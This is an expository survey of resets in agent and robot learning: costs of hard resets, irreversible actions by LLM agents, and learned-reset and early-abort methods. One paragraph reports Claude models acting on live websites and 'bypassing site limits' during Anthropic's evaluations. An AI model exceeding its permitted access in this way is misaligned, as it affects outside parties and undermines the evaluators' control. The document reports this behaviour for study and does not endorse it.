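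Memory matters more when an action has reached the outside world. If an agent pays a bill and is then restored to its state before the payment, the money is still gone, but the agent has no record of paying. Researchers in distributed computing have long known this as the output commit problem, in which a system can't take back what it has already sent.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested restores with a language-model agent and a simulated bank. The agent repeated its transfer in all 10 trials where the system restored the agent afterward, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. Banks usually catch repeats by checking a reference number, which works when an ordinary program resends an identical request. But a language model writes a new request with a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

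Here the reset itself caused the harm. The cause resembles the mismatch between files and programs, except that a bank holds one half of the mismatched state. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions that survives the restore, and answering a repeated request from the log instead of sending it again. They demonstrated the problem but have not yet tested the remedy. AgentRewind avoids one form of the problem because it restores the earlier steps from a record instead of running them again, but it can't undo a request that the agent sent during the abandoned attempt.

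Few researchers have worked on undoing such effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 included any form of rollback. The 27 cover three operations: correcting the agent's own records, cleaning up a half-finished series of steps, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The survey describes the last as the rarest but doesn't count it separately. Ding and colleagues selected the works to map a field, so the numbers indicate research attention and not how many products can undo their mistakes.

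Ding and colleagues first explain the difficulty of undoing an agent's actions in terms of ownership. An agent can overwrite its own records, but a payment or a sent message belongs partly to someone else and often can't be literally undone. The best available option is then compensation, such as a refund, which someone must have arranged in advance. Compensation also requires identifying what to compensate for. If an agent acted on a false record, someone can trace the actions that followed only if the system logged the connection when it acted, and most systems don't. The benchmarks give developers little reason to add this logging, because they check whether an action was correct and not whether anyone could reverse an incorrect one. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

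Many of the tools that agents use also appear to have effects that can't be exactly reversed. Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft ratings to 536 tools and put 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only actions. Of the other 203, they rated 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the most severe class. These ratings are uncertain. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with the help of an AI, the new rating matched the draft for only 75. But it was more severe for 67 and less severe for six, so the draft probably doesn't exaggerate the problem.

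A safer approach is to delay the effect by having the sandbox hold outgoing messages in an outbox, where a rollback can still delete them, and release them only after a check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists a system of this kind, Cordon, among several methods for isolating or reversing an agent's actions. Once an effect has been released, all of these methods depend on what the outside service allows. An outbox also doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

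Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on live websites, with minimal real-world impact. Resetting a sandbox does not undo such actions. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents later evaluations from affecting live websites, but those evaluations can no longer test how a model behaves on the live web.

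## What hard resets cost

Even a reset that restores everything takes time and effort. When a puck falls to the floor in a real-world experiment, someone has to notice, walk over, put it back and step clear of the robot arm, which does nothing useful in the meantime. Researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of hard resets, but three other measures also matter: total clock time for training, human attention (including time spent on standby), and wear on the robot. A method can improve one of these four measures and worsen another.

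### Fewer resets, more hours

Suppose a robot makes n attempts and returns the environment to a starting state by itself after each one, while a person performs R hard resets in total. If none of these activities overlap, training takes

total time = n(t_attempt + t_selfreset) + R × t_hard

where each t is an average duration. Take 1,000 attempts of 30 seconds. In one version, a person resets the scene after every attempt and the robot never does. In the other, the robot spends 30 seconds after each attempt undoing its own work, and a person steps in only 50 times.

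| Length of a hard reset | Who resets | Hard resets | Clock time | Time spent resetting by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | A person, every time | 1,000 | 41.7 h | 33.3 h |
| 120 s | Mostly the robot | 50 | 18.3 h | 1.7 h |
| 20 s | A person, every time | 1,000 | 13.9 h | 5.6 h |
| 20 s | Mostly the robot | 50 | 16.9 h | 0.3 h |

The self-resetting robot needs 95% fewer hard resets in both cases, but when a hard reset takes only 20 seconds, its training takes three hours longer. It spends 30,000 seconds on its own resets to avoid 950 hard resets, so it saves clock time only if a hard reset takes more than about 32 seconds.

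A lab might still prefer the slower run, because it needs 17 minutes of manual work instead of 5.6 hours. But those 17 minutes are spread over 50 interruptions, about one every 20 minutes, so someone has to stay within reach for 17 hours. The arm also moves for twice as long, which wears it more.

The formula treats n as fixed, although a robot that gets fewer resets may need more practice. In the simulated benchmark of Wu and colleagues, OpenVLA, another pretrained robot model, reached 65% success with a reset before every task and 37% with one every four tasks, given the same amount of practice. With one every 32 tasks, which would have avoided nearly all the resetting on a real robot, it reached 0%.

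A reset does not always delay training by its full length. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) describes a humanoid robot whose software updates the policy while an operator restores the scene. The next attempt starts when both have finished. If the update takes 15 seconds and the reset takes 20, the reset delays training by only five seconds, though the operator still works for 20.

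### Legged robots and the falling count

Walking robots were an early success in reducing the number of manual resets. In a 2018 experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues, a person had to reset a robot more than a hundred times while it learned to walk on flat ground. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained Minitaur, a seven-kilogram, four-legged robot, with almost no such help. It learned to walk forward and backward. Before each attempt, the software chose the direction that pointed toward the middle of the training area, so walking one way brought the robot back after it had walked the other way. After a fall, a hand-written routine stood the robot up again.

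On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two, when the robot got stuck in a corner. The robot learned both gaits in 1.5 hours, while the earlier system took two hours to learn one. On a foam mattress and on doormats full of crevices, the robot needed 20 to 30 manual resets, which Ha and colleagues attribute largely to the smaller training areas.

The robot still fell during a run with no manual resets. Each fall took up more than 12 seconds, longer than an entire attempt. The learning algorithm also had to keep the robot's tilt within set limits, which in simulation cut the falls during training from over 100 to about 40. At 12 seconds each, that would save roughly 12 minutes. Fewer falls would also protect the motors, which are easily damaged by falling. To reduce wear further, Ha and colleagues smoothed the jerky commands that random exploration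 produces.

A person can also reset a robot faster than a machine can. Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tried both a scripted routine and a person to get a small four-legged robot back on its feet. The routine was slow and didn't work from every position. A person could set the robot upright very quickly, but then had to keep watching it, and the software sometimes started an attempt before the reset was complete. Random exploration also loosened screws and wore out motors until the team limited the motors' power. The robot trained for 20 hours, including maintenance, spread over three days.

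### What recent studies report

Few robot-learning papers report how long their resets take. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed one session in which an operator set up each attempt at routing a cable through clips. The session lasted about 5.2 hours, but its 200 attempts contained only 104 minutes of recorded motion. Each attempt averaged 31 seconds of motion and another 62 seconds of resets, placing objects and pauses. An automatic reset on this task would therefore save clock time only if it took less than about a minute.

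Ankile and colleagues also warn that "robot time" has no standard meaning. SERL, an earlier system for fast learning on real robots, reports 31 minutes for a cable-routing task, including resets. Ankile and colleagues report 244 minutes of data collection on a different cable task, but this excludes resets, which would roughly triple the time. Reporting on human effort is even less complete. The papers on HiL-SERL and ConRFT, two well-known systems that rely on human corrections, plot how often people intervened, but neither gives a number of interventions or a total time for any task.

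*Zetta-RSR* (2026) gives one of the clearer accounts of human hours. Two operators worked four eight-hour days to record 600 demonstrations, a total of 64 person-hours including preparation, resets and breaks. The demonstrations contain 24 hours of motion, so each recorded hour took 2.7 person-hours. Later, one operator supervised four robots while they collected 600 more recordings in six to seven hours. That figure includes time when no robot needed help, which seems the right way to measure attention if the operator can't do anything else meanwhile.

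The practice system in *Find Something You Can't Do* avoids most resets by choosing tasks that the current scene allows. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. An AI model chose each task and judged the result, which took about seven of the average 47 seconds per attempt. The slowest model tested took about 50 seconds for these two steps, so with that model they would have taken up most of the run.

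Automation also takes work to set up, which the formula leaves out. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) automated the resets between tests of trained robot policies. The system restored the scene after 76% of attempts and cut the operator's time by 72%, counting each intervention as one manual reset and excluding time spent on call. But it first had to be taught 12 reset skills, with 30 to 50 human demonstrations for each, or 360 to 600 in total. The operators in *Zetta-RSR* needed 64 person-hours to record 600 demonstrations. Automation saves labor overall only if the lab runs enough tests on the same objects.

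The coding agents in *ENPIRE* need human feedback on their reset routines only once, and a fleet of robots can then share the routines. Going from one robot to eight shortened the work on a block-pushing task from about five hours to two, but it raised the total robot-hours from about 5 to 16. Wear probably rose by a smaller factor, because each robot in the larger fleet spent a smaller share of its time moving.

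### A ledger for every attempt

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded clock time, joint movement and human help for every attempt a robot made. They built a cheap six-motor arm from 3D-printed parts and trained two policies on human demonstrations. One policy places a cube in a tray and the other takes it out, so each sets up the next attempt for the other. A camera checks the result. Neither policy learned during the experiment, so the results measure the resources used in practice, not how much a robot learns from it.

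The idea came from a ten-minute pilot session. Near the end, the arm twice failed to take the cube out of the tray, hovering a centimetre or two above it. Nothing in the software would have stopped the arm, so it would have repeated the same 48-second failure indefinitely. Failed attempts took up 56% of the time the policies controlled the arm.

An obvious remedy is to call a person after a few failures, so Telrandhe and Sharma compared two rules. Under the plain rule, the software calls a person only when the cube is neither on its marked patch of table nor in the tray. Under the retry limit, it also calls a person after two failures in a row. They ran three sessions with the plain rule and two with the retry limit, for a total of 51 minutes of robot time, excluding time when a person was helping.

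| | Plain rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 30.9 min | 20.1 min |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Execution time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time spent on homing and detection | 26% | 27% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint movement per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

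Execution time is the time a policy controls the arm. It excludes homing, in which the arm returns to a fixed pose, and detection, in which the software waits for a result from the camera. These two steps took about 10 seconds per attempt, successful or not, and the attempts themselves averaged less than 30 seconds. The arm needs homing because every demonstration started from the same pose. When each attempt started where the last one had ended, the placing policy failed all five times.

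The table counts taking the cube out of the tray as a success, but to someone who wanted only the placing, it would be a self-reset. Under the plain rule, the arm placed the cube 17 times in 30.9 minutes, or once every 109 seconds, compared with one success every 50 seconds when removals also count.

### Why asking for help saved nothing

Calling a person after two failures helps only if the next attempt would otherwise be unusually likely to fail. Here it wasn't, since the next placement after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% for placements overall. The arm never failed more than twice in a row under the plain rule, so there were no long runs of failure to cut short.

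The pilot's problem had largely gone by then. Telrandhe and Sharma had retrained the policy that empties the tray, using 25 extra demonstrations that began from failure states, and it now succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. Of the 19 failed placements, 11 ended sooner than a typical successful one, most often because the gripper had let go over the tray and the cube had landed beside it.

They also replayed the logs to see what would have happened if the software had requested help only when the expected benefit justified the time. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds of a person's time, and a success took about 50 seconds of robot time. If a second of a person's time is worth the same as a second of robot time, help must raise the chance of success by 8.8/50, or nearly 18 percentage points, to be worth requesting. The estimated gain was below zero all 10 times the software could have requested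 help. The rule would never have requested it, and would have skipped two of the three stops that the retry limit caused. Nobody has yet run the rule on the arm.

The large difference in human time has little to do with the retry limit. Of the 10.4 seconds per success, only 0.8 came from stops that the limit caused. Another 2.5 went on setting up sessions, and 7.1 on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. Without one repair that lasted 130 seconds, the total would have been about 4.2 seconds per success.

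The sample is also very small. The plan called for 20 sessions per rule, but the results cover only three sessions for one and two for the other. If the rules were equally good, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 21% of the time for success rates and about 40% of the time for time lost to failures. Five of the six interventions under the retry limit happened in one session, and the team had to refit part of the wrist partway through the experiment. The retry limit doesn't change how the policies move the arm, so its lower success rate probably reflects luck or differences between sessions. The time spent on homing and detection is more certain because it was nearly the same under both rules, but another robot could have a much faster routine.

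### A moved block and a broken glass

The 130-second repair and an 8.8-second reset each count as one intervention, although the repair took about 15 times as long. The count is even more misleading when the failures differ in kind. Suppose one method needs 50 hard resets, and in each one a person spends 20 seconds putting a block back. Another method needs 10, and in each one a person spends 10 minutes sweeping up a glass the robot broke. The second method needs a fifth as many resets but takes 100 minutes of work instead of about 17. It also breaks 10 glasses, and someone might get cut.

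In *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, Zhang and Weihs (2023) propose comparing methods by their success for a given number of resets. This works for their simulated task, in which a robot moves household objects around a table and a reset means putting the robot and two objects back. But a single count would not distinguish between the other failures they describe: a shattered glass, an apple on the floor, and rubbish under a sofa that a cleaning robot could reach only with difficulty. In the last case, whether a reset happens depends on the supervisor's patience. Leaving the robot to struggle lowers the count but wastes more time.

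A better measure gives each kind of cost its own weight. Telrandhe and Sharma score an attempt by what the robot gains from it, minus

λ_t × seconds + λ_d × joint movement + λ_h × interventions

where the three weights express how much the operator minds each cost. A lab with one busy technician would set λ_h high, and a lab with fragile motors would raise λ_d. The formula still treats all interventions alike, so the glass would need a term of its own. No amount of logging can supply that weight, because someone has to decide how many moved blocks are as bad as one broken glass. A lab can at least list its resets by cause. In the six-hour run described above, 21 of the 30 interventions followed an object landing in an awkward position, seven followed objects getting wedged together, and two followed an object leaving the arm's reach. None of the three categories involves breakage, which the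 total of 30 does not reveal.

### Resets in simulation

Resetting a simulation needs no technician and breaks nothing, but it uses computing time, as restoring a sandbox does. Zhang and Weihs note that frequent resets can take a lot of computing time in simulated homes, and that popular training programs use tricks to reduce it. On one task, finding objects in simulated apartments, their method had a higher success rate than episodic training with 99.97% fewer resets.

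Resetting many parallel copies of a simulation together can also limit the training data, because the copies all reach the same stage of the task at the same time and each batch of experience covers only that stage. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spreads the resets out. On three simulated robot tasks, the staggered version reached a given success rate in less wall-clock time, even though managing the resets took some extra computation.

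Easy resets also hide how often a simulated robot fails. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated version of the four-legged Go1 robot fell 5,469 times while learning a recovery policy, which is meant to take over when the robot is in danger of falling. Training took five million steps of 0.01 seconds each, or about 14 hours on a real robot. If the robot took 12 seconds to get up after each fall, as Minitaur did, that would add another 18 hours, and few motors would be likely to survive.

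## Learned resets and early aborts

A robot that can reset its own environment needs a person only when the reset fails. *Leave no Trace*, by Eysenbach and colleagues, combines a learned reset policy with early aborts, which stop actions that the policy probably could not undo. The reset policy mainly replaces routine manual resets. The aborts matter more for safety because, if they work, they keep the robot out of situations where a person would have to rescue it.

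### Two policies with different rewards

The forward policy and the reset policy control the same arm through the same motors and differ only in their rewards. For the puck, the reset reward uses the distance from the puck to its start instead of the distance to the goal. For the cheetah, a simulated running robot, the reset reward combines closeness to the start, a bonus for standing, and a small penalty for large motor commands.

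Training repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The forward policy attempts the task for up to a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the software checks whether the reset policy could probably recover from it, and hands over control if not.
2. The reset policy tries to bring the environment back, also for a fixed number of steps.
3. The software checks whether the environment is close enough to a starting state.
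4. If the last N reset attempts have all failed, the software calls for a hard reset. Otherwise the forward policy starts again from wherever things are.

The learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning a policy can learn from actions it did not choose. The two policies can therefore share experience, and a clumsy push by the forward policy also provides data on what is hard to undo.

The method assumes that the agent can get back from at least one of the states where the task reward is highest. If the task were to break the seal on a carton, every success would need a hard reset, however good the reset policy became.

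### The abort rule

The check in step 1 uses the reset policy's own Q-values. Q_reset(s, a) is the reset reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the reset policy then takes over. The forward policy has to stop if

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

where Q_min is a threshold that the designer picks. The arm never carries out the proposed action, and the reset policy starts from the current state. Eysenbach and colleagues present this as an alternative to writing safety rules by hand, which gets difficult when the rules have exceptions. A robot should avoid hitting itself, for example, except when clapping.

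They also point out that if a successful reset gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets 0, Q_reset is the probability of success. This is exactly true only if the reward is given once and not discounted. In their larger experiments, the reset reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, so Q_reset ranges from 0 to 100 and also depends on how long the reset takes.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the reset reward is 0 until the puck is home and 1 at every step afterwards. If the puck is certain to get home in k steps, the state has a value of 100 × 0.99ᵏ, or about 82 for 20 steps. A threshold of 80 would block any push that takes more than 22 steps to undo, even if the reset always succeeded. A threshold of 10, the default in these experiments, would allow a push that left the puck only a one-in-eight chance of getting home in 20 steps. The default is therefore lenient if the Q-values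 are accurate.

Q-value estimates are often inaccurate, especially in states the agent has never visited. The software therefore trains an ensemble of Q-networks that start from different random weights, so their estimates tend to differ where they have little data. The designer can choose among three versions of the abort rule. The optimistic rule aborts only if every network's estimate is below Q_min, the realist rule aborts if the average is below it, and the pessimistic rule aborts if any single estimate is. The larger experiments used 20 networks and the pessimistic rule.

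### One abort, from fall to refusal

This example of the puck task uses invented numbers, with three networks, a threshold of 10 and N = 1. Early in training, the puck lies near the edge of the table and the forward policy proposes a hard outward push. None of the networks has any data on fallen pucks, and their estimates are 38, 45 and 52. All three are above 10, so the arm pushes and the puck falls.

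The forward policy uses up the rest of its 100 steps, and the reset policy then spends another 100 steps unable to reach the puck on the floor. The reset fails, so a person puts the puck back. If a puck on the floor earns a reset reward of 0.05 per step, its long-run value is 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5.

As training continues, the estimates for a puck on the floor drop towards 5. Bootstrapping then lowers the estimate for the push, because the software estimates an action's value from the value of the state that follows.

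Later, the puck is near the edge again and the forward policy proposes the same push. The estimates are now 7, 14 and 22. The lowest is below 10, so the pessimistic rule triggers an abort. The average is about 14, so the realist rule would have allowed the push. The reset policy takes over while the puck is still on the table and nudges it back to the start. The forward policy then begins a new attempt without anyone having to pick up the puck.

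The abort also has a drawback, because it cuts the forward policy's attempt short. If the goal is close to the edge, the agent may make no progress there until the reset policy gets better at retrieving pucks from that area. As the reset policy improves, its Q-values near the edge rise and the rule allows the agent to do more there.

The agent could refuse only because it had fallen before. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and experienced a hard reset. The method can therefore reduce the number of falls, but it can't be relied on to prevent the first one.

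### Why N failures do not prove a state irreversible

A state is irreversible only if no possible policy can recover from it, but the software can test only its current reset policy. Early in training, that policy may fail even when the puck is ten centimetres from its start. Every irreversible state will therefore produce N failures in a row, but so will some recoverable ones. If the reset policy has a 30% chance of succeeding from some position, and the attempts are independent, it will fail four times in a row 24% of the time. If it repeats the same mistake at each attempt, increasing N will not help.

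A larger N also keeps the agent stuck for longer when the puck really is out of reach, so it lowers the number of hard resets partly by delaying them. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that N should depend on how burdensome a hard reset is. It should also depend on how well one failed attempt predicts the next. On the arm that Telrandhe and Sharma built, where a limit of two failures saved no time, a failed attempt hardly predicted another failure.

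### What the experiments found

The simplest test was a gridworld, a small map of squares in which the agent can enter some squares but never leave them. Raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. On a second map with two equally rewarding goals, one of which was a trap, the reset policy kept the forward policy out of the trap.

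The larger experiments used the puck and a version of the cheetah that runs along a 14-metre cliff and can jump off. "Standard training" in the table means episodic training.

| Task | Comparison | Hard resets | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | Full method, N = 2, against standard training | Half as many | Equal in the end, but slower to learn |
| Cliff cheetah | Full method, N = 2, against standard training | About a tenth as many | Substantially higher |
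| Puck | Q_min raised to 80 | 33% fewer | Nearly the same |
| Puck | N = 1, against standard training | 64% fewer | Not stated |
| Puck | N raised from 1 to 4 | A further 60% fewer | Lower by less than 25% |
| Cliff cheetah | N raised | Almost none left | Unchanged |

The comparisons with standard training combine the effects of learned resets and early aborts. Standard training uses a hard reset after every episode, whether or not anything went wrong, so an agent that learned to reset itself but never aborted early would also need far fewer. The 78% figure for the gridworld and the 33% figure for the puck are better evidence for early aborts because they come from changing Q_min alone. Both agents in those comparisons have a reset policy and differ only in how readily they abort.

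Two of the puck results also look inconsistent. N = 2 should need fewer hard resets than N = 1, but it reduced them by 50%, while N = 1 reduced them by 64%. The 50% figure refers to reaching the same reward, so the two figures probably measure different things.

On the cliff, aborts seem to have helped the agent learn. An agent that jumps off early in an episode spends the remaining steps at the bottom, where it learns little about running.

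With a single Q-network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. Larger ensembles, up to 50 networks, slightly reduced hard resets without reducing the reward. The choice between optimistic and pessimistic rules made little difference in the larger tasks, but in the gridworld only the optimistic rule explored efficiently. The other two failed to solve the gridworld task at higher thresholds, so too much caution can keep the agent from reaching the goal.

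The agent with no hard or learned resets had failed the ball-and-cup task. An agent with only a learned reset mastered the catch, repeatedly dropping the ball back to its starting position and practising again.

Early aborts can produce a training schedule that gets harder as the reset policy improves. In one task, the reset policy had to insert a peg into a hole and the forward policy had to pull it out. At first, aborts stopped the forward policy just outside the hole, because the reset policy could not yet bring the peg back from further away. As insertion improved, the aborts happened further out. The agent learned to insert the peg and stopped needing hard resets after about a million steps. A comparison agent that always started with the peg outside the hole never improved.

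### What these results leave open

All of these experiments were simulated. Each of the larger tasks was run with five random seeds, which set different random starting conditions, and the results are medians over the runs that solved the task. In most experiments every run succeeded, but the medians exclude any that failed, and failed runs may well need the most rescues.

The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each type of reset its own penalty, but did not test this.

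Recognising a successful reset is also difficult. A simulator provides the puck's exact position, but a real robot has to infer it from noisy sensors. This also limits the abort rule. If the reset reward measures only an object's position, a cracked glass back in its place counts as a perfect reset, and the agent has no reason to refuse the action that cracked it.

### Learning when to ask for help

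A failed reset is weak evidence that a state is irreversible, so Xie and colleagues train a separate network to predict whether a state is reversible. In their method, PAINT (short for "proactive agent interventions"), the network takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, the agent is probably stuck and requests a hard reset.

A supervisor labels states by whether the agent could still have got back from them, and the network learns from these labels. An agent that is stuck stays stuck until someone resets it, so each stretch between resets consists of recoverable states followed by any irreversible ones. Labelling every state would take far too long, so the software finds the boundary by binary search. The supervisor labels the middle state, then the middle of whichever half must contain the boundary, and so on. A stretch of 100,000 steps needs about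 17 labels.

Once the output drops below 0.5, the agent takes random actions for a few hundred steps and then requests the reset. The random actions give the network more examples of irreversible states. The supervisor answers the questions when resetting the robot, so nobody has to watch it between resets.

The labels also teach the agent what to avoid. Every step in an irreversible state earns R_min − ε, slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward. Since the agent can't leave, the software can calculate the Q-value of entering such a state directly:

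Q = (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ)

If R_min is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the value is −10. In the puck example, this low value would not have to spread gradually through bootstrapping. The agent can still take the action, though, because PAINT penalises mistakes and requests help afterwards, whereas an early abort blocks the action.

Xie and colleagues prove that if the network's output is never off by more than δ, the agent loses at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)². This bound is very loose, so the case for PAINT depends on its experiments. With the same numbers, rewards between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 220, although the agent can't earn more than 100 in total.

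| Task | Irreversible event | Hard resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug | The mug leaves the marked area | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | The peg falls off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | The cheetah flips onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

The cheetah needed 750 resets to reach its final performance. In the other two tasks, the agent needed roughly one reset every 25,000 steps, and it requested them less often as training went on. The supervisor also answered 13 to 17 questions per visit on average, so the reset count alone understates the supervisor's work.

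On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods, including Leave no Trace. The comparison is somewhat uneven because this version of Leave no Trace requested help after a single failed reset attempt of 300 steps, and only PAINT had labels to learn from. In the mug task, PAINT also had 1,000 examples of irreversible states before training began. A third method, MEDAL, could not request help and used only 10 resets, but it made no meaningful progress, so a low reset count doesn't necessarily mean that a method succeeded.

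The network's errors can also happen to help. In a maze with trenches, it classified almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. This kept the agent on the route, but the same network would guide the agent poorly if the goal moved. Misclassifying irreversible states as recoverable is more dangerous. Xie and colleagues warn that the network may do this, and delay the request for help, if irreversible states first appear late in training.

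Supervisors also make mistakes. When 20% of the labels in the trenches were wrongly set to "recoverable", the agent succeeded only 60% of the time, even with a version that took a majority vote over neighbouring states. The number of labels may be easy to reduce. In the maze, asking for labels only when the network was unsure cut the number from about 3,000 to under 100. All of these tests were simulated.

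### What learning loses when resets become rare

Sharma and colleagues measured how much ordinary training depends on frequent resets. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. One agent controlled a cheetah running on an endless plain, and another controlled a fish swimming to a target. They varied the interval between hard resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and performance fell sharply in both tasks as resets became rarer.

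The cheetah's decline is surprising because it can keep improving its running without ever going back. Sharma and colleagues attribute the decline to bootstrapping. The software estimates each Q-value from the next one, and when resets are rare, this can form a chain of 100,000 estimates, which makes learning unstable. They largely solved the problem by having the software treat every thousandth step as if it were the last, without moving the cheetah.

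The same change did not solve the problem for the fish. After reaching the target, it had to swim away before it could practise again, and it had no incentive to do so. A reset therefore provides both an endpoint for the learning calculation, which software can imitate, and a fresh start, which the agent or someone else has to provide.

Sharma and colleagues then built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks with a hard reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. On a real robot, they estimate, 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets would mean one every few hours to few days. They compared five methods:

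- **Naive RL** is soft actor-critic with the broken chain and no way of resetting itself.
- **Forward-backward RL** alternates a forward policy and a reset policy for fixed numbers of steps, like Leave no Trace without the early aborts.
- **R3L** alternates the forward policy with one that earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
- **VaPRL** uses demonstrations to set the agent a series of goals that become harder as it improves.
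- **Oracle RL** gets a hard reset every 200 to 1,000 steps, as in episodic training.

The table shows the average return of the final policy over five runs, always tested from the normal starting states. The maximum return is 1 in the first three tasks, and the other three use their own scales. Higher returns are better in all six tasks.

| Method | Placing a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg | Kitchen tasks | Moving a light bulb | Walking to goals |
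|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RL | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2,705 | −239 | −1,041 |
| Forward-backward RL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2,733 | −242 | −986 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −2,639 | 729 | −186 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 | not run | not run | not run |
| Oracle RL | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,204 | 2,029 | −42 |

A learned reset was enough for the door task, and all three reset-free methods beat frequent hard resets in the mug task. But none of the three made real progress on the kitchen tasks or on the peg task, which frequent resets solved completely. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep the agent near the starting states and the goal. Without them, the peg stayed around the box with the hole, and the walking robot wandered far from its goals. In the mug task, where the reset-free methods succeeded, their policies coped better with unfamiliar starting positions.

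High reward during training can hide these failures. In the mug task, naive RL collected more reward per step during training than any other reset-free method, yet its final policy was the worst. Naive RL had an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern before designing R3L. Their simulated three-fingered hand had to move an object to a set position. With exact object positions as input, training took about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without. With camera images, it took 800,000 steps with resets, and without resets the hand never reached the required standard. Even the policy that did well during reset-free training did badly in tests, probably because the object had spent most of that training at the goal.

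"The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning" concludes that a policy that always returns to one starting state doesn't solve the problem of learning without manual resets, because the agent needs more variety in its starting states. The paper's method, R3L, therefore disturbs the scene between attempts. It also uses a more compact way of representing images. With both changes, a real three-fingered hand learned several skills without human intervention.

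### Reset-free methods since EARL

One line of work replaces trial and error with planning. *MoReFree*, the method in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024), learns a model that predicts the results of actions. The method outperformed R3L and MEDAL.

More recent work shows that some of the benefit of scheduled resets comes from moving the robot. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach targets, with and without returning the arm to its initial pose every 50 steps. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often sat still or got stuck against a joint limit.

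Their remedy compares the average reward over each 100 steps with that of the previous 100. If the average has not improved, the software puts a fixed weight on keeping actions varied, which makes the arm explore more. This recovered the lost performance for the arm and for a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor. It also worked on a real robot arm that had to keep a ball up on a screen, though in only one run. Another remedy, which normalised the signals inside the Q-network, worked in simulation but repeatedly triggered emergency stops on the real arm.

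These experiments removed only the routine resets. The four-legged robot still got a reset when it rolled onto its back, as did a one-legged hopping robot after a fall. Once training ran as one continuous stream, the hopper's original reward encouraged falling, because the robot could move faster by diving forward and letting the reset stand it up again. Farrahi and Mahmood therefore added a penalty of 500 for each fall.

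Another approach is to choose tasks that undo each other. Telrandhe and Sharma cite a 2021 experiment by Gupta and colleagues, in which a robot hand trained for more than 60 hours without human resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* applies the idea to a pretrained robot model with eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, the software randomly picks a task that the scene allows, favouring those with the lowest success rate over the last 20 attempts.

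Average success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs on the real robot. The paper argues that learning a general reset may be the wrong goal, since a robot that could restore any scene would already have most of the skills it was supposed to learn. But its method depends on reversible tasks and on a model that can already do them reasonably well. *ENPIRE* avoids learning the reset because its coding agents write routines that detect failures and try again.

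In the most direct recent test of learned resets, Wu and colleagues trained SpatialVLA to move each object back to a valid place on the table after a task, following the approach of Leave no Trace. Combining these learned resets with a hard reset every 2,560 steps worked no better than the hard resets alone. A variant that could also move the object onto another receptacle failed to learn any task. Wu and colleagues explain that the reset tasks were as hard to learn as the original ones, and that the robot could still lose objects while practising them.

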